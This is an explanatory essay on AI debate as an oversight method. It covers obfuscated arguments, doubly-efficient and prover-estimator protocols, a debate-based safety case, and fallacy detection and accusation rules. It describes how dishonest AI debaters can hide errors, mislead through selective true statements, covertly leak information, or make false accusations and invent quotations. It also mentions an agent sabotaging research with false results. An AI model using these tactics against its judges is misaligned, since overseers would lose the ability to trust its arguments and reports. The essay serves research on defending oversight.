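A debater can answer every question, keep its definitions fixed, stay within the word limit and make only relevant claims, and still lead the judge to a wrong answer. It may present a long argument with an error that nobody can find, or choose true statements that together give a false impression. Checking statements one at a time does little to prevent either, because almost every statement passes.

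### An error that neither debater can find

The OpenAI team's remedies for evasion and shifting definitions did not stop obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell in December 2020, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. Irving and others had warned years earlier that debate could fail when the best moves are too hard to compute. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often cause this failure, and that the result was hard to distinguish from honest debate.

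Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says the number is composite. It runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number has factors without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says the number is prime. It picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

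At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it could reliably tell, it could narrow down a factor by trying different values of X, but nobody can factor such numbers efficiently, and RSA encryption depends on this for its security. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, since the honest debater would have to guess again at every step. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, Bob could always choose the right half because he knew how many primes each half contained.

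Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic and don't expect it to cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The judge would then expect a capable opponent to find any flaw in the proof, but would learn little if the opponent failed to find a factor. In the physics debates, the honest side often couldn't point to such a difference in difficulty.

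### Why an honest long argument looks the same

An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. A dishonest opponent can then claim that the argument contains an error without saying where. Here, as when a dishonest debater hides an error in a long argument, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks an error is unlikely and another who thinks it is likely. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

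Random checking is more likely to catch an error when an argument contains many of them. Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random. If only one step is wrong, the judge has a 2 percent chance of finding it. If 100 steps are wrong, the judge has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one.

Twenty clean checks should therefore reassure the judge only if a flawed argument would contain many errors. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be flawed or sound. If a flawed argument would contain a hundred errors, the clean checks reduce the probability of a flaw from 50 percent to 11 percent. If it would contain only one, they reduce it to 49.5 percent, and the judge would have to check 950 steps for a 95 percent chance of finding that error.

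Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking could expose its flaws. The argument must be short enough to check, or robust enough that it leads to a false conclusion only when many steps are wrong. Honest arguments about physics were often neither short nor robust enough. The team mapped two of them, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. In the most basic steps, the widest disagreement was over whether a claim was certain or 96 percent likely, yet the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater.

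In the discussion of their post, a reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether its opponent's argument was of this kind. But the honest debater's reasons for thinking so may come from experience. A physicist, for example, may have solved enough problems to sense that one approach will get messy, but be unable to prove this to someone who hasn't. For the same reason, an honest debater can't always tell the judge how it reached its own answer. It may have used shortcuts that it has good reason to trust but the judge doesn't.

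### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest defense is to forbid a debater to leave anything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose a protocol that works as follows:

1. One debater writes out every step of its argument.
2. The opponent goes through the steps and names one that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

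An honest opponent can always find an error by examining the steps one by one. The work this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

In the RSA example, the dishonest debater could no longer offer "there is no prime factor below X" as a step, because the judge can't check it. The debater would have to rule out the possible factors in steps small enough to check, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ of them, so it could never finish the argument.

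The protocol can also handle questions on which human judgments vary. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a review of whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The debater excludes a study and estimates that 75 percent of people would agree that it has such a flaw. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters judge whether the study has such a flaw, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

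Small errors in thousands of such estimates could add up to a wrong answer. The protocol therefore requires that if no estimate is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The amount of human judgment needed then grows with K² instead of with the length of the argument.

A constant number of human judgments can still be very large. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the 2023 protocol require about 20 million judgments to settle one disputed step, though better constants may well be possible.

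A more basic limit is that the whole argument must be short enough to write down, and people must be able to check each step. For software, the debater would have to document how and why every part of the program works. Barnes and Christiano had also noted that if debaters can write out complete arguments, a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. The opponent would then save human effort, but the protocol would no longer handle arguments too long to write out, which were the ones the team had wanted recursion for.

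### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the judge must read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and transcript combined, that the judge must read to decide correctly when the honest debater plays well.

Their method resembles the 2023 protocol. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the operation's result and its two inputs, which takes log₂(m) + 3 bits for a calculation with m operations. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only in proportion to the logarithm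 of the question's length.

They also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit question. Harder calculations may need several times as many. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers the log₂(n) minimum by no more than three bits.

For the 1,000-step argument, Bob can name the faulty step in 10 bits and spare the judge hundreds of random checks, but only if he knows which step is faulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge's reading time need not be the obstacle in a long debate. However, their theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list debaters with realistic limits as an open problem.

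### Prover-estimator debate

A debater who knows that an argument is wrong somewhere, but not where, can still state probabilities honestly. The protocol must then reward accurate probabilities, which a simple win-or-lose rule does not do. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that is 98 percent likely to be true, which a dishonest debater calls 99.99 percent likely. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the exaggerated figure scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so the honest figure scores higher on average.

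*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) bases its protocol on probabilities. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely her claims are to be true. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong. If neither of them can find an error, Bob wins.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with this probability produces a provisional answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
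2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice divides the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which implies an answer to the original claim. The protocol compares this answer with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the other.
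6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
7. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. Suppose Bob first gives a claim a 90 percent probability, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60 percent. If Alice said that 90 percent was too high, she gains an average of 0.3 times the round's weight. Later rounds have greater weight, so a debater who told the truth throughout can recover early losses when the debate reaches human judgment.

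Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess, and he would usually guess wrong. Here he says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is 90 percent likely to be true. This implies that the whole claim is false, which matches what he said before, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two answers. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

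Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because the subclaims depend on one another. If he treated them as independent, ten subclaims at 90 percent each would have a 35 percent chance of all being true, and he would seem to contradict himself. Barnes and Christiano had met the same difficulty when the honest debater knew that one of two claims was false but not which one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities with computing power comparable to Alice's. The share of questions she answers correctly then limits her average reward, apart from a small error. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can get the full reward whatever Bob does, so her best strategy is to answer correctly. Developers could therefore judge from her average reward whether training had worked.

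### Stability and its price

A dishonest Bob can also exploit this protection. Suppose Alice's ten subclaims are all true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can again say that each is 90 percent likely and that exactly one is false. Each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1, but together they are enough to reject a true claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by assuming that arguments are stable. They call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in its subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means the conclusion can survive doubts about individual subclaims. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. If any two of a claim's three true subclaims are enough to establish it, ρ is only 1.5, because Bob must cast much more doubt on each subclaim to overturn the claim. In their own example, two-thirds of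 the studies in a literature review support a drug, and the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4.

The available reward shrinks as ρ rises, so training on less stable arguments takes more debates. The number needed grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, training needs on the order of 59,000 debates to get a useful signal if three-part claims depend on every part, but only about 60 if any two parts are enough.

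The protocol therefore favors arguments with several independent supports. A programmer might supply enough tests that the program still appears sound if Bob doubts any one of them. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical subclaims and leaving the less exact subclaims to debate.

The protocol still rejects an honest argument of 1,000 essential steps if Alice can't find a stable version of it, even when both debaters know that the conclusion is true. Such rejections make the protocol less useful, but they don't let false answers through, because the limit on a dishonest Alice's reward holds whether or not her argument is stable.

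The proof leaves practical problems open. Its guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct verdict on each one. Its bound on Bob's computation includes a factor that rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, from 512 for three subclaims to more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but developers can't use its procedure for constructing that strategy because the procedure requires the true answers.

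In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its current authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition. The paper is theoretical and does not establish how well the method works when language models are the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend estimating Bob's uncertainty from repeated answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. An experiment would have to show that these estimates are accurate enough and that the arguments people care about are stable.

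### What depends on solving the problem

Hidden errors matter most when someone wants to use debate to show that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

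The developer would train the agent through debate and argue that a system that plays the game well is mostly correct. Buhl and colleagues support this claim by comparing the real debate with an impossibly large one, in which debaters pursue every argument and counterargument and simulated human judges rule on every line. They assume that the huge debate would give true answers, so the real one needs to reach the same results. But the real debate might miss a hidden error that the huge one would eventually expose. A key assumption of the case is therefore that no obfuscated argument wins, and Buhl and colleagues want a proof of this for whatever protocol the developer uses.

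Buhl and colleagues hope that prover-estimator debate can supply that proof, but they give no evidence for stability. They also note that the protocol lacks cross-examination, so a debater could again switch the meaning of a term between subclaims, as in the iceberg debates. They consider the overall argument weak with current techniques and list combining the two protections as future research.

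Solving the problem of hidden errors would still leave another gap in the sketch. Before anyone uses the agent's research paper, the system debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper could pass and still mislead readers through true statements or a skewed presentation. Debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper would only partly reduce this risk.

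### Debating what the claims support

Suppose A defends its claim that the bus lane has shortened journeys with two true statements: off-peak journeys have become faster, and most hours of the day are off-peak. B can't win by contesting either statement. But the average journey time across the whole day has risen, because most buses run at peak times, when journeys have become slower.

Barnes and Christiano use meta-debate to handle such selections. Each round also includes the question of which answer is better given the claims made in that round. B can make this question the topic of the next round and explain that counting hours gives too little weight to the busiest times. Earlier rules already let a debater object to the step from the claims to the conclusion. Meta-debate makes that step a regular topic, so the honest debater never has to attack a true statement just because the protocol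 requires it to pick a claim.

Meta-debate works only if B knows what A left out and can explain why it matters. B must have seen the peak-time figures, and the judge must be able to trust them. The dispute over what the claims support can become long and hard to follow, and a debater could hide an error there too. Barnes and Christiano don't report how often meta-debate leads judges to the right answer.

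B also needs a reason to object. In meta-debate, B has one whenever the selection affects the answer under debate, because exposing the selection can win B the debate. If the selection only influences the judge's opinion on some other question, B gains nothing by objecting.

### Winning the debate while pursuing something else

Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's task objective, winning the debate, from a latent objective, some other effect it wants to have. In one of their examples, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe may prove the claim while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also forms a view about the cause, which was not debated.

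In their model, the debater picks the strategy that best serves its latent objective from among those that win often enough. They measure the effect as the number of bits of information about a hidden fact contained in what the judge sees of the debate. This measure doesn't depend on whether the judge notices the information or draws a false conclusion from it. Their results therefore show that a debate can carry extra information, but not that it misleads the judge.

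A search problem provides a simple case. The task is to find any marked entry in a list. Both halves of the list contain marked entries, but one half has three times as many, and the hidden fact is which half that is. A random search returns an entry from the fuller half 75 percent of the time. Someone who began with no idea which half was fuller should therefore be 75 percent confident that it is the half the entry came from, even though the answer only completed the task. A debater who was free to choose among the marked entries could reveal the hidden fact completely by always choosing from the fuller half.

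Cross-examination still allows debaters to signal through slightly skewed estimates. The main results quantify this for the doubly-efficient protocol for varying human judgments. With K equal to 1, a debater can shift every estimate by nearly 1/2,400 and still win about as often as an honest debater, because the shift is well within the judge's tolerance of 1/600.

The hidden information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of rounds, until the judge's view contains most of it. For a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after almost six million rounds. Holland and colleagues write ΔT in their discussion, and that would reach 1 after 2,400 rounds, but their theorem proves the slower rate. Small numerical shifts are therefore a minor concern in short debates. The choice of which evidence to mention is a more serious concern, because the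 search problem shows that a single choice can reveal much more.

Holland and colleagues add a consistency check for estimates that lean in one direction. The opponent can ask the judge to average the errors over a window of recent rounds, which mostly cancels honest random errors but leaves a steady shift. A debater whose shift is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1 percent of the time, and an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time.

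A window of 256 rounds is enough to detect the largest shifts that would otherwise be missed. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many rounds. With the paper's constants and K equal to 1, auditing 256 rounds takes about 11 billion samples of human judgment, compared with 20 million for a single disputed step. Human raters could not supply either number, so a real protocol would need a test that requires far fewer samples.

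The check also tests only for a persistent lean. Errors that change direction from round to round can cancel out in the average, and choosing between two accurate statements produces no error. Holland and colleagues therefore claim only that the check protects against the strategy they studied. They mention restricting access to transcripts, shortening debates and changing the precision of the estimates as other possible defenses, each of which needs its own analysis. Their results are all mathematical, so they don't show how often language models would pursue latent objectives this way.

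### Where rules of argument help

Holland and colleagues' debater picks the most useful of several acceptable points, which is close to choosing a topic in strategic maneuvering. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser, however, judge such a choice by its effect on the standpoint in dispute. Rusted bolts and missed repairs are relevant evidence that a bridge is unsafe, so a debater that cites them instead of an equally serious design fault has defended its standpoint properly, even if it also wants the judge to believe something else.

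The rules offer some help if the judge can notice the suggestion. A judge with the right to demand an answer could ask the debater whether it is claiming that neglect caused the damage. If it says yes, it must defend the claim, and if it says no, the judge knows not to rely on the suggestion. Asking doesn't work against a slant spread over thousands of choices, none of which suggests much by itself.

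Argumentation theory is most useful against selections of facts that mislead the judge about the question under debate. The fault is then in how the claims relate to the conclusion, which the relevance rule and the duty to answer challenges address. An opponent who knows the missing fact can explain the fault briefly, as B can with the peak-time buses, and meta-debate gives the opponent an opportunity and a reason to do so.

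For hidden errors, the theory mainly clarifies who has to prove what. Prover-estimator debate in effect places the burden of proof on Alice, because a deadlock counts against her. Whether an honest Alice could meet that burden depends on how hard the errors are to find and on how many of her claims could fail before her conclusion did. Rules of argument can't answer those questions, so a designer has to use computer science and experiments.

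## Detecting fallacies by machine and handling accusations

Anyone can find an ignored question or a misquoted opponent in the transcript, while a hidden error may go unnoticed. A program can catch some breaches of the ten rules, but most of the rules require someone to judge what a move means. A language model could make that judgment on every turn, though models make mistakes. The opposing debater could also make it and has a strong reason to complain, but may make false complaints on purpose.

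### Marking, naming and explaining

Detecting a fallacy involves marking the faulty passage, naming the fallacy and explaining what is wrong. In the bus-lane debate, a good detector would mark A's remark that someone who misreads tables is in no position to ask questions. It would call the remark a personal attack and explain that B's mistake doesn't affect whether A's "yes" covers the whole day. The explanation helps the judge most, because the judge can check it against the transcript. A wrong name does less harm, since it still draws the judge's attention to a real fault.

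*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 46 argument tasks from 33 existing datasets. In one task, the model decides whether a post on ChangeMyView, an online debating forum, attacks a person. In another, it identifies which of 13 fallacies a short text contains. In a third, it divides passages from US election debates into segments and labels the fallacious ones. SemEval 2026, a competition for language-processing systems, included a related task on evasive answers in presidential interviews.

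Both use macro F1. For each category, precision P is the share of the system's labels that are right, and recall R is the share of real cases it finds. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare fallacy counts as much as a common one.

| What the system has to decide | Material | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does this post attack a person? | Online forum | 0.87 |
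| Which of 13 fallacies does this text commit? | Short examples | 0.51 |
| Where exactly is the fallacy, and which one is it? | US election debates | 0.13 |
| Is this answer clear, ambivalent or no reply at all? | Presidential interviews | 0.89 |

Ajjour and colleagues give results by task for three open models without further training, and the first three scores are the best among these. The 0.89 is the winning score on the leaderboard in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026).

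The very low score for locating fallacies is partly due to strict marking. A passage counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that includes one extra word gets no credit. A judge would only need the right sentence. The task is easier if debaters number their claims, because the detector can then just give the number of the fallacious claim.

Some of the errors models make in naming fallacies are also debatable. In one test sentence, the writer says there must be objective right and wrong, and asks how torturing babies for fun could ever be right if there were not. Llama 3.3 called this a false dilemma and the benchmark's answer is appeal to emotion, but both labels fit. When Ajjour and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, scores on such tasks often fell. However, one model, Qwen3-32b, ran out of space before answering in 78 percent of cases, and those cases received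 random labels.

None of the 46 tasks requires a model to write out what is wrong with an argument. In the closest task, the model chooses which of two assumptions connects a reason to its claim, and the best score was 0.91. Models may therefore be better at explaining a fault than at naming it, which would suit a debate judge. All these models, including GPT-4.1, are much less capable than those in use in late 2026, so a designer can expect current models to score at least this well.

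### Evasive answers in interviews

The interview task is more relevant to debate, because a debater who avoids a question breaks rule 2, the obligation to defend. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the data as 3,756 question-answer pairs from White House interviews between 2006 and 2023. The organizers split multi-part questions, so each label applies to a single question.

*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists the nine kinds of answer in three groups. A clear reply is explicit. An ambivalent reply may be implicit, general or partial, or it may dodge or deflect the question. In a clear non-reply, the speaker declines to answer, claims ignorance or asks for clarification.

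Human annotators often disagreed about these labels. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.64 for the three broad labels and 0.48 for the nine finer ones. The competition accepted a system's label if it matched any one annotator's, which makes the winning score of 0.89 less impressive. The median score among the 41 entries was 0.72. According to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the main difficulty was telling ambivalent answers from clear replies, which human annotators also disagreed about. A stronger model can't remove this difficulty, because there is no settled label to predict.

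The labels also don't distinguish good faith from bad. The dishonest debater who asked "What do you mean by the density varying?" would get the same label as someone who didn't understand, and an honest debater who doesn't know a figure should claim ignorance. This is less of a problem for rule 2, which depends only on whether the debater answered. The protocol can repeat the question, or put it to a copy of the debater, without establishing why the answer is missing.

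### Recognizing a fallacy and resisting one

A model that can name a fallacy when asked may still fall for it in an argument. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, measured resistance with a benchmark called LoFa. It contains 1,952 factual questions, each with a wrong answer and about ten arguments for that answer, one for each of ten fallacies. Language models wrote the arguments. A trial has three steps:

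1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the trial ends.
2. The model reads the wrong answer as a bare claim, for instance that silicon is the most abundant element in Earth's crust. If it accepts the claim, the trial ends.
3. The model reads up to three fallacious arguments for the claim and answers the question again after each one.

The score is the share of the remaining trials in which the model has not switched to the wrong answer after three arguments. Saying it is unsure counts as resisting. DeepSeek-V3 resisted in about 89 percent of trials, GPT-4 in 84 percent and the largest Llama 3.1 model in 77 percent. That Llama model resisted circular reasoning 93 percent of the time, but straw men only 57 percent and equivocation only 29 percent. Equivocation switches between two meanings of a word, as the iceberg argument did. DeepSeek-V3 resisted it 87 percent of the time, so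 not all language models share this weakness.

It is uncertain how much of this effect comes from fallacies, because the models that wrote the arguments also put invented facts into them. A model that gave in may have done so because of those facts. LoFa has no comparison arguments that use the same invented facts with sound reasoning, and the bare claim in step 2 doesn't test for this because it comes without any evidence.

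Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points on one group of questions. But its resistance to appeals to authority, which started at only 39 percent, fell by about two points. A judge who reasons step by step can therefore still defer to a made-up expert, so a protocol should check sources separately.

A debate judge also has a harder task than the models in LoFa, which already knew the right answer. The judge must do more than hold firm against fallacies, because debaters can use them to defend a true answer. A judge who rejects every badly defended answer will sometimes reject the right one. The judge should instead give the faulty argument no weight and consider what remains. LoFa can't measure this skill, because all its fallacious arguments support false answers.

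### Does insincerity show?

A detector might also look for signs that a debater doesn't believe what it is saying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gathered 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked each of four models every question five times and treated its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model became inconsistent, leaving 145. The models debated both sides of these questions, with a weaker model as judge.

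All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that the same model had written for the two sides of a question. GPT-5 more often judged the argument against the model's belief to be clearer and more relevant. The insincere arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

A detector could hardly use these differences. An honest debater also has to attack when its opponent's case is false, and a detector that treated clarity and evidence as signs of insincerity would penalize qualities a judge needs. The differences are also averages over pairs of arguments, each pair written by the same model on the same question, and a judge in a real debate has no such pair to compare.

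The study does not establish whether sincerity itself made the difference. The judge chose the same side of a question in 78 to 86 percent of its verdicts, depending on the format, even though the debaters changed. If the debaters' beliefs usually matched the judge's, the sincere side would win because the judge already agreed with it. The side a model disbelieved may also have been harder to defend, and so needed more evidence and more attacks. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of belief is relatively weak.

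None of this is a serious loss for a protocol that defines bad faith by conduct.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 5 percent of the turns in a set of debates are in bad faith. A detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. In 1,000 turns, it catches 40 of the 50 bad-faith turns, but it also flags 95 of the 950 others. Only 40 of its 135 flags are right:

P(bad faith | flag) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

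False flags outnumber true ones because innocent turns are so much more common. Catching every bad-faith turn would raise the share of correct flags only to 34 percent, while cutting the rate of false flags from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 81 percent. A designer should therefore work on reducing false flags first.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain so many examples of what the system is meant to detect. In the training data for the interview task, 59 percent of answers are ambivalent. The system in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* found 87 percent of the ambivalent answers in the development data, and 87 percent of the answers it labeled ambivalent were. If the development data had the same mix as the training data, the system wrongly labeled about 19 percent of the other answers ambivalent. With the same error rates in a debate where only 5 percent of answers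 were ambivalent, about one in five of the answers it labeled ambivalent would be.

Automatically punishing debaters whenever such a detector flags them would be unfair, because an honest debater who takes ten turns has a 65 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. The detector is still useful for deciding which turns to read. A reviewer who checks the 135 flagged turns finds 40 of the 50 bad-faith turns, compared with about seven when checking 135 turns at random.

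A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. When two such detectors have the same error rates, a turn that both flag is in bad faith 77 percent of the time, but both flag only 64 percent of bad-faith turns. Two prompts for the same model are likely to share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### The fallacy charge as a move

The opposing debater can also act as a detector by making a fallacy charge, a claim within the debate that the other side has broken a rule of argument. Its knowledge of the subject may help it detect a distortion that a general-purpose model would miss. But a charge is evidence only if debaters accuse guilty opponents more often than innocent ones. If charges carry no penalty and sometimes sway the judge, a debater gains by making one every turn, and the judge then learns nothing from them.

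Charles Hamblin, whose notion of commitment underlies many dialogue games, recognized in 1970 that people who argue need a way to raise a "point of order". Erik Krabbe later treated such disputes as metadialogues, which are dialogues about the main dialogue. In *That's No Argument! The Ultimate Criticism?*, Krabbe and van Laar (2014) worked out the moves for the severe charge that the other party has offered no argument at all.

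The charge is appropriate only if someone has questioned a standpoint and its defender has accepted the duty to argue for it, then presented something else as if it were an argument. Krabbe and van Laar admit that it is often hard to tell whether an arguer has accepted this duty, because people seldom announce it. A debate protocol can settle this by having debaters label a reply "argue" if they accept the duty and "withdraw" if they don't.

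With B as the accuser and A as the accused, the exchange goes like this:

1. B says that A owed an argument at a particular point and did not give one.
2. A concedes or contests the charge. If A concedes, it must withdraw the move or repair it.
3. If A contests the charge, B has to prove it. B can argue that A made no claim at all, or that A's claims fit no known pattern of argument.
4. A can question B's proof, or explain what argument it meant to give. A doesn't have to prove its innocence, but may choose to.

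Krabbe and van Laar leave the two parties to agree on the outcome of a fallacy charge, but debaters who only want to win will never agree. A protocol needs someone to rule on the charge and a fixed way to return to the main debate. If B's charge fails, A's original move should stand and B should have to answer it. If the charge succeeds, A should still have to give the missing argument. Otherwise A could avoid a difficult question by conceding a charge.

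A charge can easily go too far. John Boehner, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected gay marriage by saying that he grew up believing in marriage between a man and a woman and that his church taught it. The commentator Michael Leon objected that this was "not an argument". Krabbe and van Laar point out that Boehner's mention of his church amounts to a rudimentary argument from authority. Leon could have called the argument weak, which would have been easier to prove.

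They recommend asking for clarification before making an accusation, since the answer may contain a real argument and the accuser can still make the accusation if it doesn't. They also suggest polite wording, such as saying that the last contribution "might amount to no more than non-argumentation" and asking the other person to show otherwise. Being polite is good advice for people, who may otherwise walk away. In a debate protocol, however, an accuser who uses this wording is asking the accused to prove its innocence, which reverses the burden of proof. The accuser should have to state its grounds first.

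### When accusations obstruct

A debater can say "That's a straw man" in four words, while the accused may need several sentences to compare its paraphrase with the original. The judge then has to follow a dispute about the charge and may lose track of the original one. Even a failed charge can leave the judge suspicious of the accused. The accused can also call the charge itself a fallacy, which starts a third dispute, and nothing in the logic of metadialogues limits how many more can follow.

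Suppose B points out that the all-day average rose from 21 minutes to 23, and A replies that this is a straw man because A never mentioned the whole day. The charge sounds precise, and to answer it B has to remind the judge that the question was about bus journeys in general and that A refused to say which hours its answer covered. By then the judge is thinking about who said what instead of the average.

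A debater can obstruct in this way without intending to. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave a language model the rules of an educational dialogue game derived from Mackenzie's DC. In early tests the model sometimes challenged everything the user said, point by point, so de Wynter and Yuan had to limit its questions and add rules about when to concede. Training to win can make the problem worse. Critics that Google DeepMind trained against a weakened judge learned to make false accusations and invent quotations.

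### A burden, a price or a ruling

The simplest remedy is to require the accuser to quote the words at fault, name the rule they break and say what the accused should have done instead. A program can check the quotation, and the accused knows what to answer. In the straw man example, A would have to quote B's version of A's claim beside A's own words, which would show that B had quoted a figure and attributed nothing to A. But a debater can still meet these requirements with a nonsensical charge, and the judge will still read it.

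Requiring debaters to stake points on each accusation gives them a reason to choose their accusations carefully. Suppose a win earns 1 point, and a debater stakes 0.05 points on each accusation and gets them back if it is upheld. If whoever rules on accusations upholds 80 percent of the valid ones and 10 percent of the false ones, a debater loses an average of 0.01 points on a valid accusation and 0.045 on a false one. A debater will still make a false accusation if it expects the confusion to raise its chance of winning by more than 4.5 percentage points, so the designer has to set the stake with the particular judge in mind.

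The penalty also makes upheld charges more likely to be correct. If it deters enough false charges that half of those remaining are valid, 89 percent of the upheld charges will be correct, compared with 30 percent at the same error rates when a detector examined every turn. The difference arises because the opponent, who has relevant knowledge and risks losing points, screens out many false charges before anyone has to rule on them.

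A third remedy is to have another person or model review each charge before the judge reads it. The judge then sees only the charges the reviewer upholds, so a rejected charge can't make the judge suspicious. If the ruling is final, it also ends the dispute over that charge. But the reviewer's errors matter more, because the judge never sees the rejected charges.

There is little evidence of how well language models would do this. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a discussion system in which a moderator model follows principles from pragma-dialectics, asks for clarification and gently points out faulty reasoning. The moderator had trouble enforcing turn-taking rules, so a program enforced some of them. All twelve people who tried the system found it easy to use, but the study did not measure whether the moderator's criticisms were correct. The participants were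 also trying to think a question through together and had no reason to deceive the moderator.

De Wynter and Yuan asked four models to assess transcripts of 51 debates and compared the results with those of five professional annotators. The models often decided that a debater had given no reasons, or no argument at all, where the annotators saw reasons. A model that made this error when ruling on accusations would uphold false charges of the kind that Krabbe and van Laar describe.

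De Wynter and Yuan are too harsh in describing the agreement between models and people as near chance. Weighted kappa ranged from 0 to 0.6 and was highest for GPT-4o's judgments of whether reasons were consistent and relevant. The human annotators agreed with each other far more about the arguments (0.86) than about who had won (0.41), which is a good reason to give whoever rules on an accusation narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains any reason for the claim.

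These remedies work best together because the accuser's grounds make a ruling possible, the deterrent to accusing limits the number of rulings, and the ruling protects the judge from empty accusations. The accused also needs a chance to reply to an accusation made in the last turn. When debaters spoke one after the other in experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge strongly favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. An unanswered accusation would add to that advantage.

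### How models answer attacks on their character

How the accused responds to a charge partly determines whether the dispute grows. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) studied responses to a related move, the attack on a speaker's character. They collected 97 such attacks from US presidential debates, had five language models respond to them, and sorted the responses into three types. In one of their examples, Donald Trump says Hillary Clinton lacks the stamina to be president. She could rebut the attack by describing her heavy travel schedule, argue that the attack does not support his conclusion, or counterattack by calling him a corrupt liar.

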